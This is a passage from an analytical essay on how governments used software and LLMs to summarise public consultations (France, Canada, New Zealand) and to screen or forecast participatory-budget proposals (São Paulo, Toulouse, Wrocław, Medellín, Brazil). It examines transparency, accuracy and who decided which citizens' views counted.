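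*Et si l'IA était au service de la démocratie* (Asseh, Dreuil and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès and the start-up Arlequin AI, is the most ambitious re-analysis. It linked each person's answers to different questions. Nearly three-quarters of respondents expressed distrust or discontent on at least one of the four themes, and about 64% doubted that the state could carry out the improvements they wanted. This adds to the official report, because separate tables for each question can't show how widely distrust was spread across people. Asseh and colleagues acknowledge that people with complaints were more likely to take part.

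Their claim that the software introduces no bias is less convincing, and it comes partly from the company's founders. The software uses clustering instead of an LLM, and analysts can adjust how finely it groups responses, which affects what they find. Asseh and colleagues concede that no software can correct the organisers' choice of questions, which left little room for Europe, foreign affairs or town planning.

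Better software also can't reconstruct how OpinionWay and Qwam sorted the answers. A current LLM would probably sort them more accurately than any of the Lille methods, but if its percentages differed from the official ones, nobody could trace the difference to particular answers.

### Did the analysts or the government decide?

The wording of the questions probably affected the results more than the analysts did. For example, Asseh and colleagues list counting blank votes in elections among the subjects of broad agreement. When the official questionnaire asked about this directly, 68.8% of contributions answered yes, according to Bégel and Vizier. Under the open question about representing political views, the official report put blank votes at 2.6%. No text analysis could have recovered the 68.8% from answers to the open question, because most people had no particular reason to mention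 blank votes there. Forum Vies Mobiles, a transport research institute, similarly points out that mobility wasn't one of the four themes, although it had set off the protests. The questionnaire did ask about travel, but as part of the ecological transition.

The analysts had real power over how to classify the answers to each question. They decided not to create a category for the 7,000 people who wanted to find their own alternatives to the car, and not to list proposals below 0.3%. These choices mattered most for uncommon opinions, which were also the hardest for outsiders to find by counting words. This was a technocratic shift in a limited sense, because neither the people who responded nor their representatives in parliament could see how the companies had sorted the answers.

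The older alternative was a multiple-choice questionnaire. Anyone can recount its results, but people can only choose from the listed answers. Open questions let them object to the questionnaire itself, and one participant wrote that all the questions were slanted. Open questions also made the count harder to check, but the government could have let people check it by publishing the labels given to the answers.

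Reading everything by hand was not realistic in the time available. The commission had recommended a team of at least 15 people to read and sort contributions as they arrived, with help from university laboratories that analyse large collections of text. Fifteen people working 35 hours a week for the eight weeks the website was open would have had about three seconds for each open answer. With a later deadline and a few hundred readers, the government could have managed without software, but it would still have had to decide which categories the readers should use and whether to publish their work.

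It is also unclear how much the percentages influenced the government. The commission had asked ministers to commit to answering every proposal in writing, with reasons. Without such a commitment, ministers could take up or ignore a popular proposal, however accurately OpinionWay had counted its supporters.

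## How were the summaries of consultations in Canada and New Zealand contested?

Canada's summary of its 2025 consultation on AI gave no figures for any theme, so readers couldn't tell how many people held each view. Critics disputed both the summary and the consultation behind it. In New Zealand, the Ministry for Regulation reported in May 2025 that 88% of submissions opposed a bill and 0.33% supported it at least partly, but the minister responsible for the bill dismissed the result.

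### Canada's 30-day consultation

The Canadian government consulted the public on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. Its online survey had 26 questions under eight headings, such as research and talent, commercialisation, and security. More than 11,300 participants wrote over 64,600 answers, or fewer than six each on average. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed an expert task force, whose 28 members wrote 32 reports.

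Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, explained its method in the official summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). ISED used a commercial survey tool, SimpleSurvey, and built its own system from four LLMs: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The LLMs cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and people checked the results at several stages. Outside researchers advised on the method, including how to find minority opinions. ISED paraphrased some of the LLMs' output in the summary and copied some directly.

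The department also published the raw answers and the task force's reports, so critics could test the summary without waiting for an information request. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa praises this openness in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* and suspects that the organizers of other consultations have used generative AI without admitting it.

They still couldn't check how the answers were sorted. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost points out that the department didn't disclose its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or how the human review worked. The department reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorising answers but didn't define success. If it means that at least 90% of answers went into the right category, up to 6,460 could be in the wrong one. The British trials suggest that the rate would be inflated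 if the reviewers saw the LLMs' category before deciding where an answer belonged.

Attard-Frost also objects that participants couldn't opt out of having LLMs process their answers, and that three of the four models came from American companies. These are reasonable complaints about privacy and national control, but they are irrelevant to the summary's accuracy.

According to ISED, the software allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", months faster than older methods. The summary came out in February 2026, about three months after the consultation closed. The software may well have saved a lot of work, but people could have read every answer. At two minutes per answer, ten people would have needed a little over six weeks, plus more time to code the answers and write a report.

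### What can a keyword count prove?

According to the official summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent and had widespread concerns about using AI too early. The summary doesn't give the number of people who expressed either view. The technology news site BetaKit asked the minister's office how the department had weighted the answers. A spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file but didn't comment on the weighting, so BetaKit counted words in the data.

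BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* describes the method. Its journalists took four themes from the official summary, used text-analysis software to find common terms, and drew up a list of keywords for each theme. A simple program then searched for those words:

| Theme | Share of entries with a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
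| Productivity | 21% |

Overall, BetaKit found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. It concluded that the public was divided.

A keyword count can show that people used a word, but not what they meant by it. BetaKit treated "automation" as a sign of interest in productivity, so it could have counted someone afraid of losing a job to automation towards that theme. "Environment" was among the ten most common word families, but one survey question asked about the "business enabling environment", and people often repeat a question's words in their answers. BetaKit also doesn't explain whether an "entry" is one answer or everything a participant wrote. If it is one answer, someone who answered all 26 questions could count 26 times.

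The figures don't show a divided public either, because the same people may have mentioned both benefits and harms. The two kinds of harm may overlap in this way, since the combined figure of 34.6% is barely higher than the 32% for ethical harms alone. If the combined figure covers every entry with either kind of harm, about nine in ten entries with an environmental keyword also had an ethical one. Many Canadians might similarly want economic growth and worry about privacy.

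The official summary lists its themes in the order of the survey's headings, so AI adoption's second place doesn't mean it was the second most popular theme. BetaKit cites that placement to suggest that productivity mattered less to people than the summary implied.

The count is still good evidence that words about harm were about as common as words about economic benefit, which nobody could have learned from the official summary. The environmental figure is striking because none of the 26 questions mentioned climate, energy or water. The department mentioned the environment under seven of its eight headings but left out how common the concern was, which a table of counts would have shown.

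### Did the summary create a false consensus?

The law professor Michael Geist (2026) had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarize the task force's 32 reports, then compared their summaries with the government's. He found that the government had softened the experts' advice into "government-speak", creating an "illusion of consensus".

Geist asked the two tools for areas of disagreement, so they were likely to find more than a tool asked only for themes. The test also covered only the experts' reports, not the public's answers. However, Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who looked through some of the task force's work, came to a similar view. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes Khan as finding the experts' diagnosis "remarkably consistent", but not their prescriptions.

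Scassa compared the summary's conclusion with its earlier pages and found signs that the conclusion had softened the public's answers. In the earlier pages, respondents wanted "meaningful regulation", strict rules for generative AI and penalties for companies that broke them. In the conclusion, the "general consensus" was that people would trust AI if its governance was open and accountable, and supported by certification, outside audits and public education about AI. Scassa calls this a convenient consensus around what the government was probably going to do anyway. The conclusion did keep one tougher demand, for strict liability laws, but listed it as a security measure.

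The penalties in the answers are missing from the conclusion, and outsiders can't tell whether an LLM or an official removed them, because the department didn't mark which passages came from the software. Officials have always been able to present a consultation favourably, but Scassa worries that describing the technology makes the result look more objective than it is. The department's use of the word "unbiased" supports this concern.

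### The open letter and the People's Consultation

The strongest opposition began before the software had produced any summary. In October 2025 more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. They wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, which they considered leading and biased towards business. The letter contains no objection to using software to analyse the answers.

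Better software would not have met any of these demands. Scassa notes that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. An LLM can't sort answers that other people had no time to write. Scassa also notes that the task force had no Black members until the government hurriedly added a law student after complaints.

The digital rights group OpenMedia made a similar point about the survey in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, saying that the government asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. This is slightly unfair, since several questions mentioned risks, biases or threats. But they asked how Canada should manage these problems, and none asked whether there were areas where it shouldn't use AI at all. Another question asked what would help Canada's AI companies "own the podium". As in France, people used the open questions to reject the premise.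 In the section on helping AI companies to grow, the official summary reports that scepticism "runs deep" and that many respondents warned of a bubble.

The signatories boycotted the official consultation and organised their own, the People's Consultation on AI. When it opened on 21 January 2026, its supporters did object to the software. ICLMG, a coalition that monitors civil liberties, complained in *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) that AI was assessing responses to the official consultation "rather than public officials". This was an exaggeration, because people reviewed the LLMs' work, but the department had not yet explained how.

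People could send a basic or an advanced submission, or hold a discussion in their community and send in the results. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that a Muslim lawyers' association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of public-sector AI, and that another group suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. A Vancouver parents' group that wants caution about AI in education warned that public debate treats AI as inevitable.

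All 65 submissions to the People's Consultation are online, and anyone can read them without software to analyse them. This makes it much easier to check than the official consultation, but the submissions are weak evidence of how common these opinions are among Canadians. Campaigners organised the consultation, and like the Yellow Vests' platform, it attracted people who distrusted the official process.

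The boycott also affected the official data. The organisers explained in their covering letter to the government that these groups had stayed out of the October consultation in protest or because they lacked the capacity to take part (letter forwarded to other participants by Marita, 2026, in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*). Neither the department's LLMs nor BetaKit's keywords could count them, so both may understate the opposition.

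### What did Canada's strategy take up?

The government released its strategy, called "AI for All", in June 2026. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon writes that it reflects the voices, concerns and ambitions of those who took part. Some of it does match what the summary reported:

| What respondents wanted, according to the summary | What the strategy promises |
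|---|---|
| Certification based on risk, and disclosure of AI use | A "Trusted AI" certification programme and work on labelling AI-generated content |
| AI education, including through libraries | Free training for everyone, with libraries as partners |
| Canadian-controlled computing | A public supercomputer and large Canadian data centres |
| A sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm | A $500 million growth fund that can take stakes in AI companies |
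| Stronger privacy protection | A new consumer privacy law |
| Opt-in consent and fair pay for creators whose work AI uses | A $50 million programme to help creators use AI |
| Strict liability laws, and penalties for breaking AI rules | Online safety laws, but no general AI liability law |

The rows about creators and liability show the biggest gaps. Global News reported that the strategy never mentions copyright, although the summary had described calls for consent and compensation. The Liberal MP Taleeb Noormohamed replied that the strategy was a "living document" and not meant to cover everything. National Magazine noted that the strategy doesn't commit the government to any new AI-specific law. The legal clinic CIPPIC welcomed several commitments that matched its own submissions but called the strategy "legally thin", arguing that trust requires enforceable rights.

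The strategy also treats public caution as an obstacle to adopting AI rather than a preference about policy. The summary's account of the online answers ended by reporting that respondents wanted a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach". The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, and describes low trust and low AI literacy as the main constraints on adoption. The government's main response to distrust is training, even for people who distrust AI after learning a good deal about it, although the promised privacy and safety laws do address some reasons for distrust.

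Even where the strategy matches the answers, the consultation may not have been the cause. BetaKit noted that the official takeaways matched much of what Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had said beforehand. When the strategy came out, Geist (2026) complained of a "disconnect" between what the government heard and what it reported. No evidence has appeared that ministers would have acted differently on a better summary, so nobody has shown that this disconnect changed the strategy.

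### Who coded New Zealand's submissions?

New Zealand's consultation was about a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which would set out principles for good lawmaking and create a board to assess whether laws followed them. Supporters thought it would reduce unnecessary regulation and protect property rights. Opponents thought it would put individual property above collective interests, constrain future parliaments and neglect the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. The Minister for Regulation, David Seymour, opened the consultation on 19 November 2024, and it closed on 13 January 2025.

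It drew 22,821 submissions, 16,101 of them by email. According to the appendix of the Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025), a consultancy, Public Voice, used an LLM to label every submission as support, partial support, opposition or unclear, following a "logic model" that the ministry had written. Ministry staff then labelled a sample, and the LLM was refined until its results "closely matched" theirs.

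| Submitter | Opposed | Supported or partly supported | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 19,718 (88.3%) | 56 (0.3%) | 2,566 | 22,340 |
| Māori tribes and subtribes | 89 (78.1%) | 0 | 25 | 114 |
| Organisations | 301 (82.0%) | 20 (5.4%) | 46 | 367 |

The ministry doesn't give the size of the sample or the rate of agreement, so its account of the LLM's accuracy is even vaguer than Canada's 90% figure. But the task was much easier than choosing among dozens of themes, and LLMs are generally good at telling supporters from opponents. The margin was also very wide. Even if every unclear submission had been in favour, support would have been only 12%. For supporters to be the majority, the LLM would also have had to misclassify about another 8,700 supportive submissions as opposed.

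The LLM recorded submitters' positions but not their reasons, so staff read and tagged 939 submissions by hand to identify the reasons. They selected submissions from organisations and Māori tribes or subtribes, and any others longer than 10,000 characters (roughly 1,600 words). Another 605 submissions met these criteria but reused somebody else's text, so staff grouped them and left them out of the charts. The 939 made up 4.1% of submissions but 34.4% of all the text.

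This choice gave organisations far more weight. Organisations and Māori tribes and subtribes together supplied about 2% of all submissions but nearly half of the hand-coded ones. Organisations were also more likely than individuals to support the bill. The executive summary lists six common reasons for opposing the bill and six for supporting it, although opponents outnumbered supporters by about 265 to 1. Readers could easily correct for this because the totals come first, unlike readers in Canada, who had no totals.

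### Did the ministry ignore short submissions?

In May 2025 someone used New Zealand's freedom of information law to ask why the Ministry for Regulation had "chose[n] to disregard" submissions under 10,000 characters. The requester suspected that it had included organisations because they were less opposed to the bill. In its reply, *Official information request* (2025), the ministry denied disregarding anyone. It pointed out that the count covered every submission, and said it had picked long ones for close reading because they were likely to contain more detailed feedback. Staff had read all the emails in the consultation inbox to identify what they were, and hundreds of other detailed submissions, including some from academics and lawyers.

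The denial is accurate about the count but less convincing about people's reasons, because a submission with three clear paragraphs against the bill was included in the total while its arguments were left out of the charts. The ministry was confident that its analysis "captured the full range of views". It could have tested this by tagging a few hundred short submissions at random and checking them for anything new, but neither document reports such a test.

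Officials set this rule, which the software didn't require. The LLM may still have made it easier to adopt, because the ministry could include everyone in the headline figure without coding everyone's arguments.

### Were most of the submissions from bots?

In June 2025 Seymour told the broadcaster RNZ that 99.5% of the submissions were fakes that somebody had produced with a bot. He later said he had meant online campaigns, which don't produce a representative sample of the public.

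Taken literally, Seymour's claim doesn't fit his own ministry's figures. If 99.5% of submissions were fake, only about 114 were genuine, but organisations and Māori tribes and subtribes sent 481. The ministry's staff had checked by hand every email that the software attributed to one of these groups. Of the 481, 81% opposed the bill and 4% supported it at least partly, so opposition would still have far exceeded support if Seymour had excluded all submissions from individuals.

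The ministry's documents contain evidence of campaigning but none of bots. Software flagged possible duplicates, which staff confirmed and removed. The figures imply that about 580 of the roughly 1,060 long submissions from individuals reused text from elsewhere. Each person may have read the text and agreed with it, so reused text doesn't show that a submission came from a bot. Staff who read the emails might have missed some fakes, because a well-written fake looks like any other email and the methodology describes no test for automated submissions. That is a reason for some doubt about individual emails, but it doesn't support a figure of 99.5%.

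Seymour's later point about campaigns is much better. People who oppose a bill have more reason to write in than people who mildly support it, and the ministry said it hadn't assessed whether submitters represented the population. A minister can fairly argue that a consultation isn't a referendum. That is a reason not to treat the 88% figure as a measure of public opinion, but it doesn't answer the submitters' arguments.

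### Was either case a technocratic shift?

The four test questions give different answers for the two countries:

| | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the categories? | The department chose the questions and headings. It didn't explain who settled the themes. | The ministry chose the four positions and staff tagged the reasons. |
| Can citizens see how? | They can see the raw answers and the models' names, but no prompts or counts in the summary. | They can see the counts and the rule for close reading, but not the LLM's instructions or error rate. |
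| Can they reverse it? | The summary describes no way to challenge a label. | They can email concerns about how the ministry reflected submissions, but it doesn't promise to change anything. |
| Would the result have differed without the tool? | The themes and wording might have. Nobody has shown that the strategy would have. | The large majority against the bill almost certainly would not have. |

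The technocratic shift in Canada was limited. Officials and their software determined which demands became a "consensus", and outsiders could see that some demands were missing but not find out why. The department had probably written summaries without counts before, so the lack of numbers may not be new. The LLMs added another stage that outsiders couldn't inspect, and their output went straight into parts of the text. Publishing the raw answers reduced the department's control because it allowed BetaKit to produce a rough rival count.

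New Zealand is mainly a case of a politician setting aside a result. The ministry's officials worked for the minister who was promoting the bill and could have obscured the opposition with vague phrases about a range of views, but they put the 88% figure in the executive summary. In the same summary, they announced that the government would introduce the bill anyway, and Parliament passed it that November. Seymour's talk of bots sounded like a technical objection, but he could go ahead because he was a minister in a government with a majority, and he could have done so even if volunteers had counted every submission by hand.

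## How can software narrow citizens' proposals before and after a vote?

New Zealand's minister could set aside the submissions on his bill because a consultation doesn't bind a government. Residents in a participatory budget also get a vote, which ought to make them harder to ignore. But they can vote only on proposals that reach the ballot, and officials then decide how to carry out the winning ones. Software can influence both stages.

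Three kinds of tool matter most here:

- Drafting assistants help residents turn an idea into a proposal, usually through a chatbot. If the chatbot's advice comes from officials' rules and earlier decisions, residents may drop an idea before any official has seen it.
- Forecasting models estimate from past results how many votes a new proposal would get. Officials who use the estimates to draw up a ballot are guessing what voters want before voters have had a say.
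- Classifiers group similar proposals, or assign each one to a subject or department. This can determine which other proposals it competes with and who judges it.

In the cases below, governments were already using online platforms, but the AI was still an idea or an experiment:

| Place | In use | Only proposed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | A participation platform, feasibility review by officials, appeals | AI drafting help and automatic feasibility checks |
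| Toulouse and Wrocław | Public votes on shortlisted projects | Forecasts of which projects will win |
| Medellín | Online voting, a spending map, a planning website | A phone app built mainly around voting |
| Brazil's federal government | A platform for proposals and votes, review by ministries | Automatic sorting of proposals by subject |
| Scotland (2021) | A participation platform | Software that groups proposals and summarises comments |

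### São Paulo's feasibility stage

São Paulo launched its Participe+ website in July 2020, when the pandemic had made public meetings impossible. The site runs on Consul, free software that Madrid's city council created, and lets residents submit proposals, support them and vote. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, Silva and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2025 round of the city's Citizen Budget, which set aside R$10 million for each of 32 districts.

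Residents submitted 2,414 proposals, about 60% of them at public hearings and the rest online. In each district, an elected residents' council chose ten and added five of its own, based on old demands the city had never met. City departments and district offices then judged whether these 15 were feasible, and residents held a non-binding vote on the ones that passed.

Officials rejected 30% of the proposals, mainly because they conflicted with the city's existing plans. In 2025 the councils could appeal for the first time, and had five working days to submit detailed technical or legal reasons. They filed 217 appeals, and officials changed their decision in 18% of them.

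These figures are not quite consistent. Fifteen proposals in each of 32 districts make 480, and 30% of that is 144, fewer than the number of appeals. Either the councils challenged some proposals more than once, or the 30% refers to a larger total.

Sousa and colleagues take the low success rate of appeals as a sign that many of the rejected proposals were incompatible with the city's plans. They may be right, but the office in charge had only seven staff, who couldn't examine every appeal thoroughly in the time allowed, so some appeals may have been wrongly rejected. Districts with well-organised councils also filed 73% of the appeals, so residents elsewhere had much less chance of getting a bad decision changed.

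Officials can also narrow a proposal after the vote. To fit the winning proposals into the budget bill, staff rewrite them in standard budget language, so "build daycare center" becomes "expansion of daycare network". Parents who voted for a centre nearby could end up with extra places on the other side of the district. For 2024, municipal systems recorded 89% of projects as completed, but on-site inspections confirmed only 37%. AI was not involved in either the rewriting or the completion records.

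### What would a drafting assistant change?

Sousa and colleagues propose having AI check proposals for feasibility while residents are writing them. The software would compare a draft with the city's plans, budget laws and earlier projects, warn the resident at once about any conflict, and suggest a version that might pass. They want the city to explain the criteria and let people appeal against the automatic assessment. They also warn that a city without good data, trained staff and rules for its algorithms could end up with the "technocratization of the participatory process".

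A companion paper, *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (Sousa, Machado and Vaz, 2025), describes a chatbot that would ask residents what problem they want to solve, who would benefit and what resources they would need, and then write the proposal. In one example, a resident complains that the street in front of a school is "dark and dangerous", and the chatbot turns this into a request for more lighting. The resident may also have been worried about traffic, but the proposal mentions only the lights.

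Their longest example is about an imaginary resident, Ana, who wants a lab with about ten computers and Wi-Fi for children who can't do their homework because it needs the internet. The chatbot's draft adds training for volunteers, a cost of $15,000 and an estimate of more than 200 beneficiaries, none of which came from Ana. The chatbot also reports a 70% overlap with a neighbour's proposal for free Wi-Fi at the same community centre, and suggests that the two could be combined. Ana can refuse, but someone new to the process might mistake the suggestion for a rule. Free Wi-Fi is not much use to a child without a computer, so the 70% figure understates the difference between the two ideas.

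An automatic feasibility check raises a bigger problem, because a resident who gives up after a discouraging message leaves no rejected proposal for anyone to appeal. The city's rejection rate will also fall, which will look like an improvement. In São Paulo, officials reversed about 39 of their own decisions when councils challenged them. A chatbot that relied on the officials' initial judgements would have repeated those mistakes at a stage where the councils couldn't see them.

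Human helpers can have the same effect, as when delegates in New York learned to propose only what city agencies already funded. A chatbot could spread this effect much further, because it would give the agencies' view to everyone writing a proposal, including people who would never have met an official.

### Forecasting which projects will win

In *Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could predict the results of a vote from project descriptions and the results of an earlier vote. They wanted to help organisers who receive more proposals than they can process. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, spent months reducing more than 1,300 proposals to a shortlist of 20.

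They used two votes from each of two cities:

| | Earlier vote | Vote to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Toulouse, France | 2022: 200 projects, 4,532 voters | 2024: 183 projects, 7,260 voters |
| Wrocław, Poland | 2016: 52 projects, 67,103 voters | 2017: 50 projects, 62,529 voters |

The researchers asked two LLMs, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, to estimate how many votes each project would receive. In separate tests, they gave the LLMs no past results, a list of all earlier projects and their votes but no descriptions, or full details of the earlier projects most similar to the new one. They compared the forecasts with those of older machine-learning methods and with a baseline in which simulated voters chose projects at random.

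They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each forecast ranked the projects:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Perfect agreement gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0. They also compared the predicted winners with the real ones by dividing the number of projects on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Method | Ranking, Toulouse | Ranking, Wrocław | Winners, Toulouse | Winners, Wrocław |
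|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no past results | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, list of past projects | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, similar past projects | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Older method with the best ranking | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 Turbo's ranking score of 0.35 for the Toulouse ballot means that it puts the more popular of two projects first about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss. Llama scored higher in Wrocław, at 0.51.

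The results for winners are much less impressive. In Toulouse, 72 projects won funding. If the predicted list was the same length, a score of 0.36 means that GPT-4 Turbo identified about 38 of them, compared with 31 or 32 for the random baseline. In Wrocław, where eight projects won, it did hardly better than chance. It also predicted vote counts poorly. Even with details of similar projects, its estimates for Toulouse were off by about 65 votes on average, compared with about 70 for the random baseline. The average project there received 119 votes.

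The older methods did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and cost far less to run. A newer model might do better, but no model can learn much about what a city's voters prefer from a single earlier vote.

### How a forecast could become a filter

Zambrano and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to rank proposals before officials check feasibility and cost. They tested shortlists of the top 30% of the predicted ranking, or about 55 projects in Toulouse. The best LLM shortlist there included 28 or 29 of the real top 55 (an overlap score of 0.35). If Toulouse had relied on it, nearly half of the 55 most popular projects would have been kept off the ballot.

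The error could be larger in practice. Every project in the data had already passed the city's screening, because only those projects had vote counts. Organisers would use the tool on unscreened proposals, which include vaguer and stranger ideas, and nobody has tested its accuracy on them.

A filter like this would also tend to favour the kinds of projects that won before. Suppose a city has funded many playgrounds and has never had a proposal for a repair workshop. The software has to base its estimate on projects that have little in common with the workshop, and the estimate comes out low. Officials have time to review 50 proposals and the workshop is ranked 80th, so it never reaches the ballot. The following year's data contain more votes for playgrounds and still none for workshops, and the city has no way of finding out whether the workshop would have won.

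A forecast based on old results can also disadvantage groups of people. The number of voters in Toulouse rose by 60% between the two votes, and the model was trained only on the smaller group's votes. If a city makes a special effort to bring in people who have never voted, such a forecast will underestimate support for the projects they like.

Zambrano and colleagues recognise several of these dangers. A proposal for something the city has already built would score highly, even though the city doesn't need another. Proposers might copy the wording of past winners, and the range of projects could shrink. In Toulouse, GPT-4 Turbo also tended to rank expensive projects highest. The researchers call their work an exploratory proof of concept and say that organisers should use the ranking only as a starting point for human review.

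Their best argument is that the present system is obscure too. Committees often choose the shortlist behind closed doors, without clear objectives, and a documented algorithm would at least let outsiders test how it treats different proposals. That is an advantage over unexplained cuts like those near Madrid. But the vote is meant to measure popularity, whereas a reviewer who rejects a proposal as illegal or too expensive gives residents information that a vote couldn't. Using the forecast only to decide which proposals officials review first is less drastic, though it still excludes low-ranked proposals if officials run out of time.

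### Medellín's voting app and what replaced it

In Medellín, Colombia, residents decide how to spend 5% of the public budget. The city introduced the process citywide in 2004, partly to reduce violence by giving excluded people some power, and added online tools in 2017. For *Designing for inclusion and designing for exclusion*, Dajer (2023) studied the process through 70 interviews, seven focus groups and 80 observations. The tools didn't use AI, but the study is unusually informative about who designed them and whom they helped.

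Armed groups and well-connected local leaders had sometimes captured the money, and residents disagreed about whether technology would make this harder or easier. Some hoped online voting would bring in new people and weaken the leaders who always won. In 2017 the city sent out a bus fitted with computers to teach people to vote online, and some who used it said it gave them more opportunities to take part. But in one poor district, residents complained that some people had bought SIM cards to vote several times, while others couldn't get into the voting site. City staff later said the tools had increased participation but that older people and people with bad internet connections had trouble using them.

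Dajer also directed a team of six developers and designers who built a new tool with residents and officials. The first prototype was a phone app mainly for voting, and the focus groups didn't like it. Many people distrusted government apps and didn't want one taking up space on their phones, and many didn't understand the budget process well enough to use it. Participants also worried that the app would widen the gap between the vote and the neighbourhood planning that was supposed to come first, and make it easier for a few people to capture the money.

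The team replaced the app with a website called Nuestro Desarrollo ("Our Development"), where residents could learn about the process, identify what their area needed, propose projects, vote, and follow the spending. The app would have narrowed residents' choices without rejecting any proposals, because it would have let them choose among projects but left the discussion of what the neighbourhood needed to whoever already ran the meetings.

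Residents had less control over how the city used the website. Dajer licensed it to the city government in 2019, and officials adapted it to their own procedures and used only some of its features. Nobody has evaluated the version the city uses. Dajer's evidence is mainly what participants said, so it can't show how many votes or projects any group gained or lost. Dajer also helped to design the tool, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. The focus groups did change the design, though, and none of the AI proposals for São Paulo has gone through a similar test.

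### What happened to Brazil's 8,254 proposals?

Brazil's federal government asked the public to help write its 2024–2027 plan, which sets priorities and targets for public spending. From May to July 2023, 1.4 million people took part through a new website, Brasil Participativo. Each person could submit up to three proposals and vote for up to three citizens' proposals and three government programmes.

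Menezes, Bezerra and Baccarin (2024), in *Entre dinâmicas digitais e presenciais*, found that people had almost nowhere to discuss the proposals. The website allowed voting but no debate. The government also held a public meeting in every state, but it chose about ten speakers per meeting in advance and gave each roughly three minutes. Under these conditions, groups that could mobilise many voters did best. The five most popular proposals all concerned the training, pay, careers or legal position of particular workers, including nurses and highway police.

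The government announced that it had incorporated 76.5% of proposals into the plan. This sounds as if three-quarters of the public's ideas succeeded, but the percentage refers to a much smaller group:

| Stage | Proposals | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by citizens | 8,254 | 100% |
| Sent to ministries as the most voted | 760 | 9.2% |
| Judged to be within the plan's scope | 528 | 6.4% |
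| Incorporated fully, partly or with conditions | 404 | 4.9% |
| Incorporated fully | 308 | 3.7% |

The 76.5% is 404 of 528 proposals. The Brazilian government's *Um planejamento de governo com a impressão digital do povo brasileiro* explains, on its last page of results, that the figure covers only the most popular proposals within the plan's scope. It also shows that the ministries incorporated 76 of the 404 only in part and 20 only with conditions.

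The biggest cut in the drop from 8,254 proposals to 404 came from the votes, so it would be unfair to blame officials for all of it. The government forwarded the 50 most popular proposals overall and the 20 most popular for each of 38 ministries and similar bodies, and nobody could have expected it to adopt ideas that hardly anyone supported.

Officials had more power over the next cut, when they decided what belonged in the plan. According to Menezes and colleagues, the government judged half of the 50 most popular proposals unsuitable for direct inclusion and passed many of them to ministries to deal with. A four-year plan may well be the wrong place to settle a pay dispute, but tens of thousands of people used their votes on such proposals and might have chosen differently if they had expected this. The ministries then reviewed the remaining proposals for technical feasibility. The software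 hardly affected either decision, since it had only collected the proposals and counted the votes.

### Two official counts

Anyone who tries to check the 76.5% finds that the government published two sets of numbers. Brasil, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Participação social na saúde*, compared a report from August 2023 with files that officials last changed between November 2023 and April 2024:

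| | August 2023 report | Later files |
|---|---|---|
| Fully incorporated | 308 | 307 |
| Partly incorporated | 76 | 93 |
| Incorporated with conditions | 20 | 28 |
| Not incorporated | 124 | 80 |
| Total | 528 | 508 |
| Share incorporated in some way | 76.5% | 84.3% |

Ministries may have changed their minds after August, which would be good news for some proposers. But the researchers found no explanation for the difference, so a person whose proposal was among the missing 20 can't tell what happened to it.

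The researchers were mainly interested in health, which attracted more votes than any other subject. The August report counts 25 health proposals and says the government incorporated 17 of them in some way. The later files contain only 21, of which it incorporated 16. Other ministries accepted a larger share. The education ministry turned down four of 37 proposals, and the ministry for agrarian development accepted all 30 at least in part. Of the three most popular health proposals, only the one about training community health workers appears in the later list. The other two, which called for raising nurses' minimum pay and enforcing minimum pay for dental workers, had about 145,000 votes between them.

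Brasil and colleagues probably undercount the votes for health proposals outside the top 20. They calculate that these proposals received only 29 votes between them, because they put the total for health at 306,740. The government's figure is 360,740, so they seem to have swapped two digits. By that count, those 1,205 proposals received about 54,000 votes, or 45 each on average.

### Sorting proposals into the government's categories

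Because each ministry received its own top 20, a proposal's chances depended on the list it was in. The 20th-ranked health proposal had 1,459 votes. Among the proposals that speakers presented at the state meetings, the most popular one on Indigenous rights had only 243, and it still went forward. Separate lists kept small subjects from being outvoted by the big professional groups, but moving a proposal to another list could also decide whether it went forward.

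Brasil and colleagues found 22 health-related proposals listed under ministries and offices other than health. Nurses' pay appeared under industry, planning and the president's communications office. A proposal for Indigenous health clinics was listed under the Ministry of Indigenous Peoples, and the government incorporated it. If it had been listed under health, it would have needed more than 1,459 votes to be considered.

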